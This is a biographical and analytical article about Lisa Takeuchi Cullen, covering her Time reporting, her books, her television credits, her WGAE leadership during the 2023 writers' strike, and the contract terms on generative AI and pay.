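# Lisa Takeuchi Cullen: journalist, television writer and president of the Writers Guild of America East, 2023–2025

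## From Time magazine to television writing

Lisa Takeuchi Cullen is a Japanese-American journalist, author and television writer who was president of the Writers Guild of America East from September 2023 to September 2025. She grew up in Kobe, Japan, worked for *Time* magazine until 2009, and has published a book of reportage and a novel. Her series credits are on two NBC dramas, *Law & Order: SVU* and *The Endgame*.

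The Writers Guild of America East (WGAE) is the union for film and television writers who live east of the Mississippi. It also represents broadcast and online journalists, and it has a vice president for each of its three sectors: film, television and streaming; online media; and broadcast, cable and streaming news. Newsroom staffs bargain with their own employers, as those at HuffPost and CBS News have done. Screenwriters work under one industry-wide contract. The WGAE and its larger sister union, the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW), negotiate it jointly with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies.

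That contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets minimum pay and working terms for film and television writers, and the rules for who gets credit for a script. A writer's agent can ask for more than the minimum, but companies that have signed the agreement may not pay less.

### Reporting for Time

Cullen wrote for *The Daily Targum*, the student newspaper at Rutgers University in New Jersey, and graduated in 1992, according to Rutgers' *Behind the Scenes of the Writers Strike*. According to her author biography at the bookseller Powell's, she also attended Columbia University's journalism school, held a fellowship from the International Reporting Project and wrote for *Money*, the personal-finance magazine. At *Time* she was Tokyo correspondent and later a staff writer in New York.

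One of the Tokyo stories stayed with her for more than a decade. On June 29, 2001, a Japanese woman accused a US Air Force sergeant of raping her outside a nightclub in Okinawa, the southern prefecture where the United States stationed about 25,000 service members. He said that she had consented. Time's Asia edition ran *Okinawa Nights* that August, while he awaited trial. In it, Cullen and her colleagues covered the accusation, the clubs around the bases, the diplomatic quarrel over handing him to the local police, and how his being Black affected people's judgment of him. They also compared the local newspapers' picture of constant American crime with the prefecture's own figures. US personnel had committed 1.7 percent of the crimes in Okinawa since 1972, Time reported, and made up 4 percent of the population. The article's boldest claim was that prosecutors might never have indicted a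 Japanese man on the same facts. Lawyers and a rape counselor described how badly Japanese courts and newspapers treated women who brought such charges. This gave the claim some support, but the reporters offered no comparable cases against Japanese men.

Two weeks later, *Sex and Race in Okinawa* (Cullen, Bennett and colleagues, 2001) told the same story in a different order for readers of the US edition. The Japanese scholar 相田 (2010) compared the two versions in *Sex and Race in Okinawa (TIME, August 27, 2001) を読む*. The Asia edition opened with the events of the night, while the US edition opened with the sergeant's plight in jail, which made it easier for a reader to sympathize with him. 相田 also found five themes in the US version: harsh detention and trial procedure, Japanese racism, Japanese women as sexual figures, Japanese sexism, and a Japanese habit of associating Americans with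 crime. All five had already appeared in *Time*'s coverage of Japan during the 1990s, and 相田 thought they might develop into stereotypes but had not yet done so. The criticism applies more to the magazine than to Cullen, who shared the byline with three others and may not have chosen the new opening.

A year later she wrote Time's *Changing Faces* (2002), a long report on cosmetic surgery in Asia, with help from six reporters in six cities. It begins in Tokyo, where a surgeon threads a permanent crease into a 21-year-old's eyelids and reshapes her nose and chin, all in under ten minutes. Cullen reported a million procedures a year in Taiwan, twice as many as five years earlier, and more than 200,000 lawsuits against Chinese practitioners in a decade. She wrote that Indonesia had 43 licensed plastic surgeons and an estimated 400 illicit procedures a week in its capital. She credited the Chinese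 figure to an official consumer newspaper but gave no source for the Taiwanese and Indonesian ones. The case histories are more convincing. In one, a Thai actress accepted free liposuction in return for a public endorsement, was left scarred, and sued the hospital, which denied responsibility.

### *Remember Me*

In 2003, the editors of *Time* asked Cullen to look into new trends in funerals, according to PopMatters' *Remember Me by Lisa Takeuchi Cullen*. Her article, Time's *What A Way To Go*, opened with a widow in Miami who had asked a funeral home to re-create a sports stadium around her husband's coffin. Cullen attributed the change mainly to baby boomers, who were beginning to think about their own deaths and wanted something personal. One funeral home in Fort Lauderdale had held about 100 nontraditional services in the previous year, up from a handful five years earlier. Time reported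 that families could also have ashes mixed into concrete "reef balls," sent into orbit on a rocket, or turned into diamonds by a company called LifeGem.

The assignment grew into her first book, *Remember Me: A Lively Tour of the New American Way of Death*, which Collins published in August 2006. Five other reporters had contributed to the article, but Cullen did the traveling for the book herself. She walked around a funeral directors' convention, sat in on classes at a mortuary school, helped a pilot scatter ashes from his plane, watched a burial at sea in one of the concrete reefs, and attended a Hmong family's 76-hour funeral in Minnesota. Kirkus Reviews' *Remember Me* noted that Cullen used the present tense for what she had seen and the past tense for what organizers, friends or relatives had told her, which lets readers tell the two apart.

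She found that cheap Chinese caskets and plain cremation were reducing funeral homes' ordinary business while boomers with particular tastes demanded ever more elaborate ceremonies, as Publishers Weekly's *Remember Me* (2006) summarized it. The country had 22,000 funeral homes, 89 percent of them family-owned. Deseret News' *Bury yourself in entertaining book* repeated some of the book's survey figures: 62 percent of boomers wanted a "personalized" funeral, 71 percent of respondents in another survey did not want a traditional one, and 14 percent asked for a party in their honor. At least the first figure came from the National Funeral Directors Association, whose members stood to sell the personalized services.

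New businesses had grown up to meet the demand, and Cullen called the people who ran them "end-trepreneurs." LifeGem charged from $2,500 for a quarter-carat diamond to $14,000 for a full carat. A place in an artificial reef cost between $2,000 and $5,000. In Westminster, South Carolina, she visited the country's first "green" cemetery, which buried bodies without embalming or fancy caskets. Mummification cost $63,000, not including the case. Cullen described the process in detail but had not watched it.

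Reviewers mostly enjoyed the book but complained about its tone. Kirkus Reviews called Cullen "mostly an amiable guide" but "occasionally flippant," and thought the best scene was her Buddhist grandfather's funeral in Japan, where relatives lifted the bones from the ashes with chopsticks. Deseret News found the style close to chirpy at times but called the journalism "good" and "solid." PopMatters was much harsher, objecting that too many chapters went to one-off schemes few boomers would choose, such as freezing or mummification. Its reviewer also compared the book with *The American Way of Death* (1963), Jessica Mitford's exposé of the funeral industry, which Cullen's subtitle alludes to.

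The point about one-off schemes is fair, since a $63,000 mummy is little evidence of how most Americans bury their dead. The comparison with Mitford is less fair, because Cullen had told readers she was not out to debunk the industry, and a survey of new customs is legitimate. Still, she had gathered the prices, and a more suspicious reporter might have asked whether grieving families were getting their money's worth.

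### A novel and a pilot

Cullen's second book also began as a *Time* article, about the wives of pastors. She introduced the article on her workplace blog for the magazine in March 2007 with a mock job advertisement that listed erratic hours and pay of $0. *Time* reported that in surveys by the Global Pastors Wives Network, eight in ten wives said their husbands' congregations did not appreciate or accept them, and just as many wished their husbands had another profession. The network is a support organization for these women, so it is not the most neutral source, and the article's interviews are more telling. *Pastors' Wives Come Together* describes a former social worker in rural Indiana who had begun discussing theology on a blog because any opinion she gave at church could be taken for her husband's.

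The article circulated among the people it was about. Cornwall (2007), in *Job Description*, described church friends of his wife as "kind of surprised" by it, and Hunt (2007), in *Pastor's Wives*, directed her readers to Cullen's blog.

Cullen left *Time* in 2009. In 2013 Plume, a Penguin imprint, published her novel *Pastors' Wives*, about three women married to pastors at a Southern evangelical megachurch. "I used to be a journalist. Now I make stuff up," she wrote in her Goodreads author note. But she told Novelicious that she was still "an obsessive reporter and outliner" who mapped out a plot in detail before writing, because invention was hard and the tools of journalism kept her from despair. Nearly all the praise on Penguin Random House's page for the novel is the kind that publishers solicit, including a line from a *Time* columnist, so it is weak evidence of how the novel was received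 outside her circle.

She planned a third book, *Okinawa Nights*, a murder mystery about a young reporter for a New York news magazine. The novel drew on her 2001 story. Ten years later, her guild biography still listed two books.

By the time the novel appeared, Cullen had sold a television drama. Networks traditionally chose new series from pilots, which are single trial episodes. They bought far more scripts than they filmed, and most pilots did not become series. In January 2013 CBS ordered a pilot of Cullen's script *The Ordained*, according to SpoilerTV's *CBS Orders Three More Comedies and a Drama to Pilots* (2013).

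The idea came from her late father, who had once been a Catholic priest. She described the plot in Publishers Weekly's *Debut Novelist Sells Television Pilot to CBS*. A priest from a political dynasty learns in confession about a conspiracy against his sister, the mayor of New York. His vows forbid him to reveal it. He trained as a lawyer before his ordination, so he leaves the priesthood and takes up law to investigate.

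Cullen's first script attracted a strong cast. *Pilot Season* reported that Charlie Cox got the leading role, as Abrams, and the cast also included Sam Neill, Audra McDonald and Hope Davis. R.J. Cutler directed the pilot for CBS Television Studios, and Cullen wrote it and served as a co-executive producer, according to TheWrap's *Emmanuelle Chriqui, Sam Neill Cast in CBS Political Drama Pilot*. They filmed in New York, including at the Waldorf Hotel and outside Yankee Stadium.

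CBS left *The Ordained* off its fall line-up in mid-May, at the "upfronts," the week when the networks present their schedules for the coming season. TVLine's *Pilot Season 2013* (2013) explained that a pilot left off the schedule at that point rarely goes any further. Cullen went back to pitching.

### Working in series television

She later worked on the staff of other people's shows. She was co-executive producer on *The Endgame*, a thriller that NBC ran for one season in 2022. That rank is usually just below the showrunner, the writer who runs the series. She was also consulting producer on *Law & Order: SVU*, a police drama on the air since 1999. Both titles normally belong to writers. A consulting producer is typically an experienced writer who helps shape stories and scripts, often part-time, without the full duties of running the production.

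She also had an overall deal with Universal's television studio when she was elected. Under such a deal, a studio pays a writer for a fixed term in exchange for her new ideas and often her work on its existing shows. The writer gets a steady income, which is rare in the trade, but the studio does not have to make anything. In 2023–24 Cullen was developing several drama series for Universal, which WGA East did not name.

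| Project | Her part | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| *The Ordained* (CBS) | Writer and co-executive producer | Pilot filmed in 2013; no series |
| *Law & Order: SVU* (NBC) | Consulting producer | Broadcast series |
| *The Endgame* (NBC) | Co-executive producer | Broadcast series, one season |
| Other drama pilots for Apple, Netflix, ABC, NBC, CBS, A&E and Warner Bros. | Developer | Development |
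| Drama series for Universal | Developer | In development in 2023–24 |

One further credit is doubtful. IMDb's *Lisa Takeuchi Cullen* lists her as a writer on HBO's "Unt. Anna Delvey," about the woman who posed as a German heiress in New York, but her guild biography omits it. "Unt." is short for "untitled," so this was most likely a script in development. It is a different project from *Inventing Anna*, the 2022 Netflix series about the same woman. The two biographies agree on *SVU* and *The Endgame*, but they share so much wording that they probably come from one text, so the IMDb version adds little evidence for those credits.

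A staff job on a network drama used to support a writer for most of a year. A full season ran to about 22 episodes. The writers worked out the stories together in a room, drafted scripts separately and came back to revise them while earlier episodes were being filmed. Writers with producer titles generally earned a fee for each episode the show made, whoever wrote it, and a separate payment for any script of their own. The length of the season therefore mattered as much as the rate. At the same fee per episode, a season of ten pays less than half as much as a season of 22.

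Residuals provided income between jobs. A company pays them to the credited writer, under formulas in the MBA, when it reruns or resells an episode. Cullen told Rutgers that if an episode of *Law & Order* played overseas or repeated on cable, a check would arrive months later. She called that money "absolutely lifesaving and career-sustaining." The old formula did not carry over to streaming. Actors from *Orange Is the New Black*, one of Netflix's biggest early hits, posted photographs of residual checks for two or three cents.

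## The 2023 strike and her election as president

When streaming residuals became a reason to strike, Cullen had spent more than six years on the council, the elected body that governs the WGAE. She first won a seat on September 15, 2016, as one of seven freelance members, a category for those working mainly in film and television. WGA East's *2016 WGAE Council Election Results* (2016) marks each incumbent's name but not hers. Members re-elected her in 2018 and 2020.

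Much of her work there concerned who gets hired. She co-chaired the Committee for Inclusion and Equity and started the Salons, a network of groups for members who share a background or identity. In WGA East's *2021 Candidate Statements* (2021), she reported six Salons, including one for women that she chaired and one for Asian Americans that she co-chaired. She also created Diverse Writers of the East and a companion database for people who had not yet qualified for membership. Together, the two listed more than 700 television writers who were women, nonbinary, transgender or people of color. She lobbied in Trenton for New Jersey's film tax credit to cover writers' rooms, and in Albany for a diversity credit.

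Cullen made these claims as a candidate, and she did not say how many writers had found work through the databases. But the guild recognized her service in 2020 with its Richard B. Jablow Award, which, according to WGA East (2025), honors the lawyer who helped found the union and wrote its constitution.

### The dispute over online journalists

Cullen ran for vice president in 2021, during a dispute over who belonged in the guild. The WGAE had organized Gawker Media in 2015 and then more than two dozen other newsrooms. Her slate estimated that journalists were approaching half of the membership, and some screenwriters feared becoming a minority in their own union. In July 2021 the council told members by email that the guild had stopped taking on new digital newsrooms while it assessed its membership, citing the changing balance between news and freelance members and the cost of organizing.

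Eight of the 21 council members published a dissent. They said that the council had made the decision, not the executive director as the email claimed, and that money was not the issue. One of them, the journalist Hamilton Nolan, told Poynter (2021) that the guild was financially strong and did not need to raise dues. He called it "an identity issue."

TheWrap's *Why WGA East’s Digital News Organizing Spree May End Under New Leadership* named Cullen and Michael Winship, the candidate for president, as backers of the pause. Their Inclusion and Experience ticket wanted a new structure in which each part of the guild would run its own affairs. According to TheWrap's *WGA East Elections*, the rival Solidarity Slate wanted to keep organizing and worried about a proposal to move the digital unions into a separate guild. In her candidate statement, Cullen did not mention the pause but called for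 the full membership to discuss the guild's future. "None of this is the fault of our digital media members," she said in a CNN Business report carried by ABC 17 News.

All seven Solidarity candidates won council seats, and Cullen, Winship and Christopher Kyle, the candidate for secretary-treasurer, ran unopposed. Cullen received 1,313 votes, more than any other candidate. The turnout reported in WGA East's *2021 WGAE Council Election Results* (2021) works out to about 2,030 voters, so more than a third of them did not vote for her.

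The two camps then had to govern together. After months of talks with an outside facilitator, the council unanimously proposed dividing the guild into its present three sectors. Members approved the plan in June 2022 by 1,567 votes to 40, with 24 percent turnout, according to WGA East's *WGAE Members Unite and Approve Constitutional Changes, Union Moves Forward Into #NextChapter* (2022). Each sector now elects its own vice president and council members and controls its own contracts and benefits. All members still elect the president and secretary-treasurer.

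Screenwriters got 12 of the 20 ordinary council seats, online journalists five and broadcast journalists three. This was close to their shares of eligible voters in 2023, which were 58, 28 and 14 percent. According to WGA East's *#NextChapter* (2022), the council also promised a bigger organizing budget and a committee from all sectors to advise on organizing targets. The online journalists stayed in the guild, and the screenwriters no longer had to fear that journalists would outvote them on the MBA. The guild credited the whole council with the compromise. Cullen, who had a year of her term left, became vice president for film, television and streaming, the sector with the next big negotiation.

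### The argument over pay

The writers' contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), expired on May 1, 2023, and they went on strike the next day. According to Cullen, the contract covered 11,500 people, about 2,000 of them in the WGAE. The main issues were pay, working conditions and limits on AI. On June 2 she made the writers' case to listeners and callers in *The WGA Strike at One Month*, on the New York public radio station WNYC.

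She complained about mini-rooms, small groups of writers that studios hire for a few weeks instead of employing a staff for most of a season. A show like *Law & Order* kept its writers for 40 weeks or more. A mini-room might last ten weeks, and she had once worked in one that lasted three. Writers had to combine several such jobs, and the few who stayed on, especially showrunners, were "breaking themselves" to finish the series.

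Some writers could not take another job between seasons, even when they had no work, because a studio could keep them under contract. Cullen called this problem "span," but the guilds' summary of the talks, WGA (2023), lists span and exclusivity separately. Span rules protect writers whose fee per episode has to cover too many weeks of work, while exclusivity rules limit a studio's power to keep writers from working elsewhere. Before the strike began, the two sides had tentatively agreed to improve both, including by raising the earnings limit for exclusivity protection from $325,000 to $350,000. The hardship Cullen described was real, but it was no longer one of the main obstacles to a deal.

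Cullen objected that a streaming service paid the same residuals for a worldwide hit as for a show with a handful of viewers. An actress from *Orange Is the New Black* had just told her about a check for 27 cents. Streaming companies also kept their viewing figures secret, though Cullen expected advertisers to make them release some. She said the guild had won coverage of internet work in the 2007–08 strike, before anyone knew what streaming would become. In 2020, as the pandemic began, negotiators had concentrated on health and pension plans and had not dealt with streaming residuals.

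The studios saw the 2020 contract differently. It had raised streaming residuals by 46 percent starting in 2022, according to AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions on Some* (2023), and many writers had only just begun to receive the money. The AMPTP calculated that the writer of a one-hour episode for Netflix or Amazon would receive $72,000 in residuals over three years. Neither that figure nor the 27 cents describes a typical writer. The 27 cents went to an actress on a series that ended in 2019, while the $72,000 goes to the credited writer of an episode under the newest formula. A staff writer without a script credit gets none of it. Cullen's point about hits was stronger, since the $72,000 would be the same however many people watched.

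The studios objected mainly to the guild's demand for a minimum number of writers on each show. They called it a "hiring quota" that would make them employ people a series did not need, and pointed out that some shows have a single writer. They also denied that writing had become gig work. Citing the guild's own data, they said the median job on a streaming series lasted 20 to 24 weeks and paid a staff writer on minimum rates between $91,000 and $109,000, with health and pension benefits. Cullen's three-week room was therefore an extreme case. Still, the median was little more than half of the 40 weeks she remembered from network television, which supports her broader point that jobs had become shorter.

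The guilds' summary set out the two positions as they stood on May 1:

| Issue | Guilds' proposal | Studios' offer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rises in minimum pay | 6, 5 and 5 percent | 4, 3 and 2 percent |
| Writers on a ten-episode series | At least eight | Rejected |
| Length of employment on a series | At least three weeks per episode, up to 52 weeks | Rejected |
| Rooms hired before a series order | At least six writers for ten weeks | Rejected |
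| Extra residual for popular streaming shows | New payment, with disclosure of viewing figures | Rejected |
| Foreign residual for a one-hour episode on the largest services, first year | $20,018 | $8,007 |

The guilds valued their proposals at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. The AMPTP disputed the guilds' arithmetic, saying its offer on minimum pay alone was worth $97 million, not the $41 million the guilds had counted.

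On August 11 the studios offered a guarantee of ten weeks in development rooms (AMPTP, 2023), the length the guilds had asked for in May. The number of writers per show was harder to settle. In a September statement, the AMPTP still complained that the guild had made only "a single modest change" to its position on staffing.

### Stopping production

A studio with finished scripts can keep filming without its writers. The WGAE therefore sent pickets to sets and soundstages, often before dawn, so that members of other unions would refuse to cross, most importantly truck drivers in the Teamsters and crew members in the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE). Cullen told WNYC that two or three people were sometimes enough, even at two in the morning in Brooklyn. Writers had not used the tactic to any real effect in 2007, according to Artdaily's *Predawn picket lines help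 writers disrupt studio productions*.

LaborPress' *Harnessing cross-union solidarity, Writers Guild of America shuts down a dozen TV* described how about six writers stopped a day's work on the Showtime drama *Billions*. Catering truck drivers saw the pickets outside a Manhattan warehouse and turned away. A strike captain said the producer then sent much of the crew to another location in Brooklyn, where more pickets were waiting. On May 8, in a post reproduced by Gizmodo, Cullen announced that the New York teams had also shut down *Evil*, *Severance* and *Daredevil*. By mid-May the guild claimed to have shut down at least a dozen productions in the city.

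She gave $250,000 as a rule of thumb for the cost of a day's production. At that rate, a dozen lost days would cost the studios $3 million, far less than the $343 million a year that separated the two sides' positions. The pickets probably put more pressure on the studios by delaying shows the studios needed for later in the year.

Crew members who refused to cross picket lines lost a day's wages, and sometimes a whole job. Cullen described one attempt to limit these losses at an *American Horror Story* shoot in Maplewood, New Jersey, where she and others arranged with a shop steward for IATSE members to go in and clock on for the day. The Teamsters arrived later and refused to cross, so the crew got paid and the picket still disrupted filming.

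A caller named Jim told Cullen that he supported the strike "100%." He had been working on a television series in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which his employers had called strike-proof because the scripts were already written. Then picketers came from Los Angeles and shut it down. He said that 300 people, many of them living paycheck to paycheck, lost their work, and that some of the crew had been willing to cross the picket line. He asked what she would say to them.

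Cullen said that she felt for them and that writers lived paycheck to paycheck too. She argued that stopping production would end the strike sooner, and that the jobs would disappear anyway, "whether it's now or three months from now," if nobody was writing new scripts. She blamed the studios for refusing to negotiate. Her argument works for the industry as a whole, but less well for Jim's crew, whose scripts were finished and who might have worked through the summer without the pickets. Jim also asked whether the writers would ever strike in support of IATSE. Cullen replied that the guild had always stood with IATSE, but she did not promise a strike.

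### Her part in the negotiations

The joint negotiating committee had 24 appointed members and six officers of the two guilds who served by virtue of their office. Cullen was one of the six, according to WGA East's *WGA Announces 2023 MBA Negotiating Committee*. David Goodman and Chris Keyser co-chaired the committee, and a professional chief negotiator led the bargaining. Rutgers, her old university, wrote that Cullen "played a key role in the negotiations," though her formal position was more modest.

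She attended the talks. She told Rutgers that on the first day of in-person negotiations, leaders of the Teamsters and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, came to the writers' caucus room to show their support. But she did not describe drafting a proposal or settling a disputed term herself. There is much stronger evidence of her importance on the picket lines and in the press, where she spoke for the WGAE throughout the strike.

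### Election and settlement

Winship had been president from 2007 to 2017 and had agreed to return in 2021 for only two years, to help with the constitutional changes. On August 1, 2023, the guild announced that Cullen was the only candidate to succeed him. mxdwn (2023) reported that she had already been elected, but voting did not open until September 6.

Voting closed on September 21, with the strike still on, and the guild announced Cullen's victory that day. A rare joint statement from the studios and the writers had raised hopes of a settlement, the Associated Press reported the same day in Fortune's *Rare joint statement by Hollywood studios, screenwriters offers hope that nearly 5-month* (2023). Only 13.3 percent of the 7,166 eligible members voted for president and secretary-treasurer, according to WGA East's *2023 WGAE Council Elections Results* (2023). Turnout was 19.1 percent among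 screenwriters, 8 percent among broadcast journalists and 7.5 percent among online journalists. Both offices were uncontested, so members had little reason to vote, and the low turnout is poor evidence of what they thought of her.

Cullen was the first person of color and the third woman to lead the WGAE. In her victory statement, which Today quoted, she said a fair deal with the studios was "a when, not an if," and promised to keep pushing for more equity among storytellers. In the longer text published in TheWrap's *WGA East Officially Elects Lisa Takeuchi Cullen as President*, she also promised to fight for the guild's journalists and podcasters. Two years before becoming president of all three of the guild's sectors, she had backed the pause on organizing new digital newsrooms.

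Cullen's term as president began on September 22. Negotiators reached a tentative agreement with the AMPTP on September 24, her third day in office. Most of the bargaining had taken place while she was vice president. Hoffman (2023) reported in *WGA strike to end Wednesday, members authorized to return to work* that the WGAW's board and the WGAE's council then voted unanimously to end the strike at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on September 27, after 148 days. Writers could return to work before voting on the contract.

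Writers ratified the agreement on October 9 by 8,435 votes to 90, or 99 percent, according to WGA's *2023 MBA Ratified* (2023). It was to run until May 1, 2026. Cullen told Rutgers that it improved streaming residuals and added a bonus for shows that became global hits, which addressed the complaint she had made on the radio in June. The actors had been on strike since July and still had no deal. In a joint statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Writers union votes to ratify contract, ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes*, Cullen and the WGAW's president, Meredith Stiehm, asked writers to keep joining the actors' picket lines.

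## Her case on AI and what the contracts delivered

Besides better pay, the writers wanted limits on generative AI, software that learns patterns from existing work and produces new text, images or other content. In her WNYC interview in June 2023, Cullen demanded that AI not write scripts or create source material, and that companies not train it on writers' work. Source material is existing work that a script draws on, such as a novel, and it affects the writer's credit and pay.

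Cullen told WNYC that AI was "a plagiarism machine" that took in writers' work and produced something similar. She warned that studios could soon use it to replace writers, but she also said that AI "cannot replace humans." The two statements are compatible if the first is about jobs and the second about quality, since a studio can replace a good writer with a poor substitute. She offered no evidence for the second claim beyond what writers knew "in our bones." She also said that writers "aren't Luddites" and were willing to discuss how AI could be useful to everyone.

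During the strike she also argued that AI scripts would lack diversity and fail to reflect recent progress on inclusion, according to *Writers fighting for their fair share now have to worry about AI* from America's Work Force Union Podcast. The concern fits her years on the guild's inclusion committee, and it is plausible because a model trained on decades of scripts learns largely from a period when the industry hired far fewer women and people of color to write. But this was a prediction, and a studio could ask the software for more varied characters. It would be harder to make up for jobs lost by the writers in her databases.

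Cullen's three demands were also the guilds' formal position. According to the WGA, by May 1, 2023, the studios had rejected them and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. Cullen said on the radio that the studios "refused to even negotiate on AI." This was nearly true, since a yearly meeting would have committed the studios to very little.

On May 4, the AMPTP wrote on behalf of the studios that AI raised "hard, important creative and legal questions for everyone" and needed a lot more discussion. It said writers wanted to use AI without any change to the credit rules, which was complicated because nobody could copyright AI material. The studios also argued that the existing contract already limited the word "writer" to a person, because it excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material, the contract's term for scripts and similar writing. AI text could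 therefore never earn a writing credit. That definition did not settle how much a studio had to pay a person who worked from an AI draft.

### The rewrite fee

Cullen was worried about this case. She told WNYC that a studio could have AI produce "a very bad script," hire a screenwriter to "rewrite" it at a much lower rate, and refuse to pay the writer for the original because a machine had written it. She said studios were already talking to guild members about such work and trying to get them into meetings. In October she told Rutgers that studios had been trying to do this before the negotiations. She named no studio, script or writer in either interview, so her account is better evidence that studios had approached writers than that anyone had done the work.

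The studios certainly had a financial incentive. These are the guild's minimum fees for a film that costs $5 million or more:

| Period | Original screenplay, without treatment | Rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | $111,694 | $40,622 | $71,072 |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | $117,279 | $42,653 | $74,626 |
| May 2026 to May 2027 | $126,899 | $46,152 | $80,747 |

A treatment is a prose outline, which a studio can commission separately. Under the WGA's published rates for the year before the strike, a studio could cut the minimum fee by 64 percent if it classed work on an AI draft as a rewrite. For cheaper films the saving was about half, since the minimum was $54,561 for an original screenplay and $26,646 for a rewrite.

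WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* shows that the 2023 contract raised both fees by 5 percent, so a rewrite still cost 36 percent as much as an original. But the two sides agreed that a writer's work on an AI draft would not count as a rewrite.

The agreement published by WGA (2023) has a new Article 72 on generative AI, with an example almost identical to Cullen's. A company gives Writer A an AI-produced screenplay to rewrite. The company must pay the minimum for a screenplay, plus an extra fee that applies when a writer has no assigned material, meaning material the company supplies as a starting point. In the contract's first period these were $95,951 and $21,328, together the full $117,279 for an original screenplay. If the company later hires Writer B to revise Writer A's version, Writer B gets the ordinary rewrite fee.

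A second example covers television, where Cullen worked. If a studio supplies a story generated by AI, it must pay the writer for both the story and the teleplay (the script). Just before the strike, the minimum for an hour of network prime time was $41,773 for both and $27,484 for the teleplay alone.

Many established writers earn more than these minimums, which matter most to writers with little bargaining power. Those writers would also find it hardest to turn down a low-paid rewrite.

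### What the 2023 agreement covered

The studios had offered much more than annual meetings before the strike ended. In its September statement, the AMPTP said its proposal guaranteed that AI would not affect writers' pay, credit or separated rights. Separated rights are those the writer of an original story keeps even though the company owns the script, such as the right to publish it as a book. The AMPTP complained that the guild had not answered its request to identify any remaining gaps in the offer. The final agreement includes all three guarantees.

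Cullen told Rutgers that the contract now established that "a writer has to be a human," though she admitted that this sounded ridiculous and made people laugh. Her summary is accurate but incomplete. Under Article 72, AI is not a person and cannot be a writer, and what it produces is not literary material "under this or any prior MBA." But the studios had already read the old contract this way in May, so this was the least new part of the article. The bigger gain was that a machine's draft could no longer reduce a human writer's pay or credit.

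Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI* pointed out that the guilds' deal regulated AI without prohibiting it. Cullen told Rutgers that a studio could no longer ask a writer to fix a bad AI script at the lower rate paid for revisions. She was right about the rate, but a studio can still generate a script with AI and ask a writer to fix it.

Article 72 also does not forbid a studio to film an AI script that no person has rewritten, which would leave no writer to pay. A studio has some reasons not to try this. The AMPTP itself says nobody can copyright AI material, so competitors could reuse the text, and the guilds had also won minimum staff sizes on series. But Cullen assumed in her example that the AI script would be bad enough to need a human to rewrite it. As AI drafts improve, a rule about paying the rewriter protects writers less.

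The guilds came closer to winning their second demand. A company may still give a writer AI text to work from, but that text does not count as source material when the guild decides credits. The rule covers only AI text that the company has not already published or exploited, so a studio could release an AI-written story as an e-book and then hire a screenwriter to "adapt" it, avoiding the extra fee of $21,328. The companies promised not to publish AI text to evade the rule, but the guild could find it hard to prove why a company had published something.

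Companies must also tell a writer when AI produced the text they want the writer to use. The WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a broader duty than the contract does, saying that companies must disclose any material that AI generated or that incorporates AI-generated material. Article 72 requires disclosure only when the company tells a writer to base a script on text produced by AI. If a writer uses AI with the company's consent, the draft counts as literary material rather than as something AI produced, so a second writer could apparently receive it without learning that the first had used AI.

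The pay rule depends on studios being honest about their use of AI. In 2023 a studio that hid the fact that a screenplay was AI-generated could have paid a writer $42,653 instead of $117,279, and the writer might never have found out. The WGAE asks members to report any AI-generated material that companies give them.

Cullen's remark about Luddites fits the terms on writers' own use of AI. A writer may use AI if the company consents, and must follow the company's policies. The writer's pay and credit stay the same. A company cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, but it can require the use of a program that generates no text, such as a plagiarism checker.

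The writers gained least on the use of their scripts to train AI. Article 72 preserves their freedom to argue that companies infringe their rights through this training, but it gives them no new power to prevent it. Both sides reserved their legal rights because the law was uncertain and changing quickly. The companies also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss their current and planned use of AI.

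When her interviewer at Rutgers suggested that the guild had won most of its key demands, Cullen answered, "We really did." On AI, the guild won most of its key demands about pay and credit, but not those about training.

### The 2026 agreement

After Cullen left office, members ratified the next contract, which runs from May 2, 2026, to May 1, 2030. The WGA quoted her successor, Tom Fontana, as saying that the guilds would turn to enforcing it while monitoring trends in streaming and AI.

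The new contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds a rule about training. According to the WGA's summary, a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. It cannot veto the license, and the company does not have to agree to pay.

Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm, read the rule as covering licenses to third parties for AI systems available to the public. On that reading, a studio could train a system for its own use without notifying the guild. The rule also would not affect AI companies that copied scripts without a license, to which Cullen's plagiarism charge applies most directly. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI and said that licensing scripts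 for training would become "slightly more onerous." That seems right, but the notices could still alert the guild to deals in which it could seek a share, and by 2030 it may have a list of them to bargain over.

The 2026 contract also added a separate minimum for a "page-one rewrite," in which a film writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. WGA's *2026 Schedule of Minimums* sets it at $57,500 for films that cost $5 million or more, compared with $46,152 for an ordinary rewrite. The new rate raises pay for replacing another person's script, but only when the writer's contract uses the term "page-one rewrite." A studio could not use it to get a cheap rewrite of an unpublished AI script, because all the 2023 AI protections still apply, as WGAE's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* confirms. The studio would owe the writer at least $126,899 for that work.

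### The plagiarism charge and copyright law

Plagiarism, or presenting someone else's work as one's own, is not itself a legal claim, so writers who want to sue an AI company usually have to allege copyright infringement. The company's main defense is fair use, which in American law allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

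Cullen's phrase combines two accusations that courts treat separately. One is that AI companies copy writers' work to train their models, and the other is that the models' output is too similar to that work.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in lawsuits by book authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on the authors' books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The authors had not alleged that the model gave users copies of their work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing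 works.

Neither ruling supports a general claim that training is unlawful copying. Chhabria's reasoning suggests that screenwriters would need to show that AI scripts were reducing demand for theirs.

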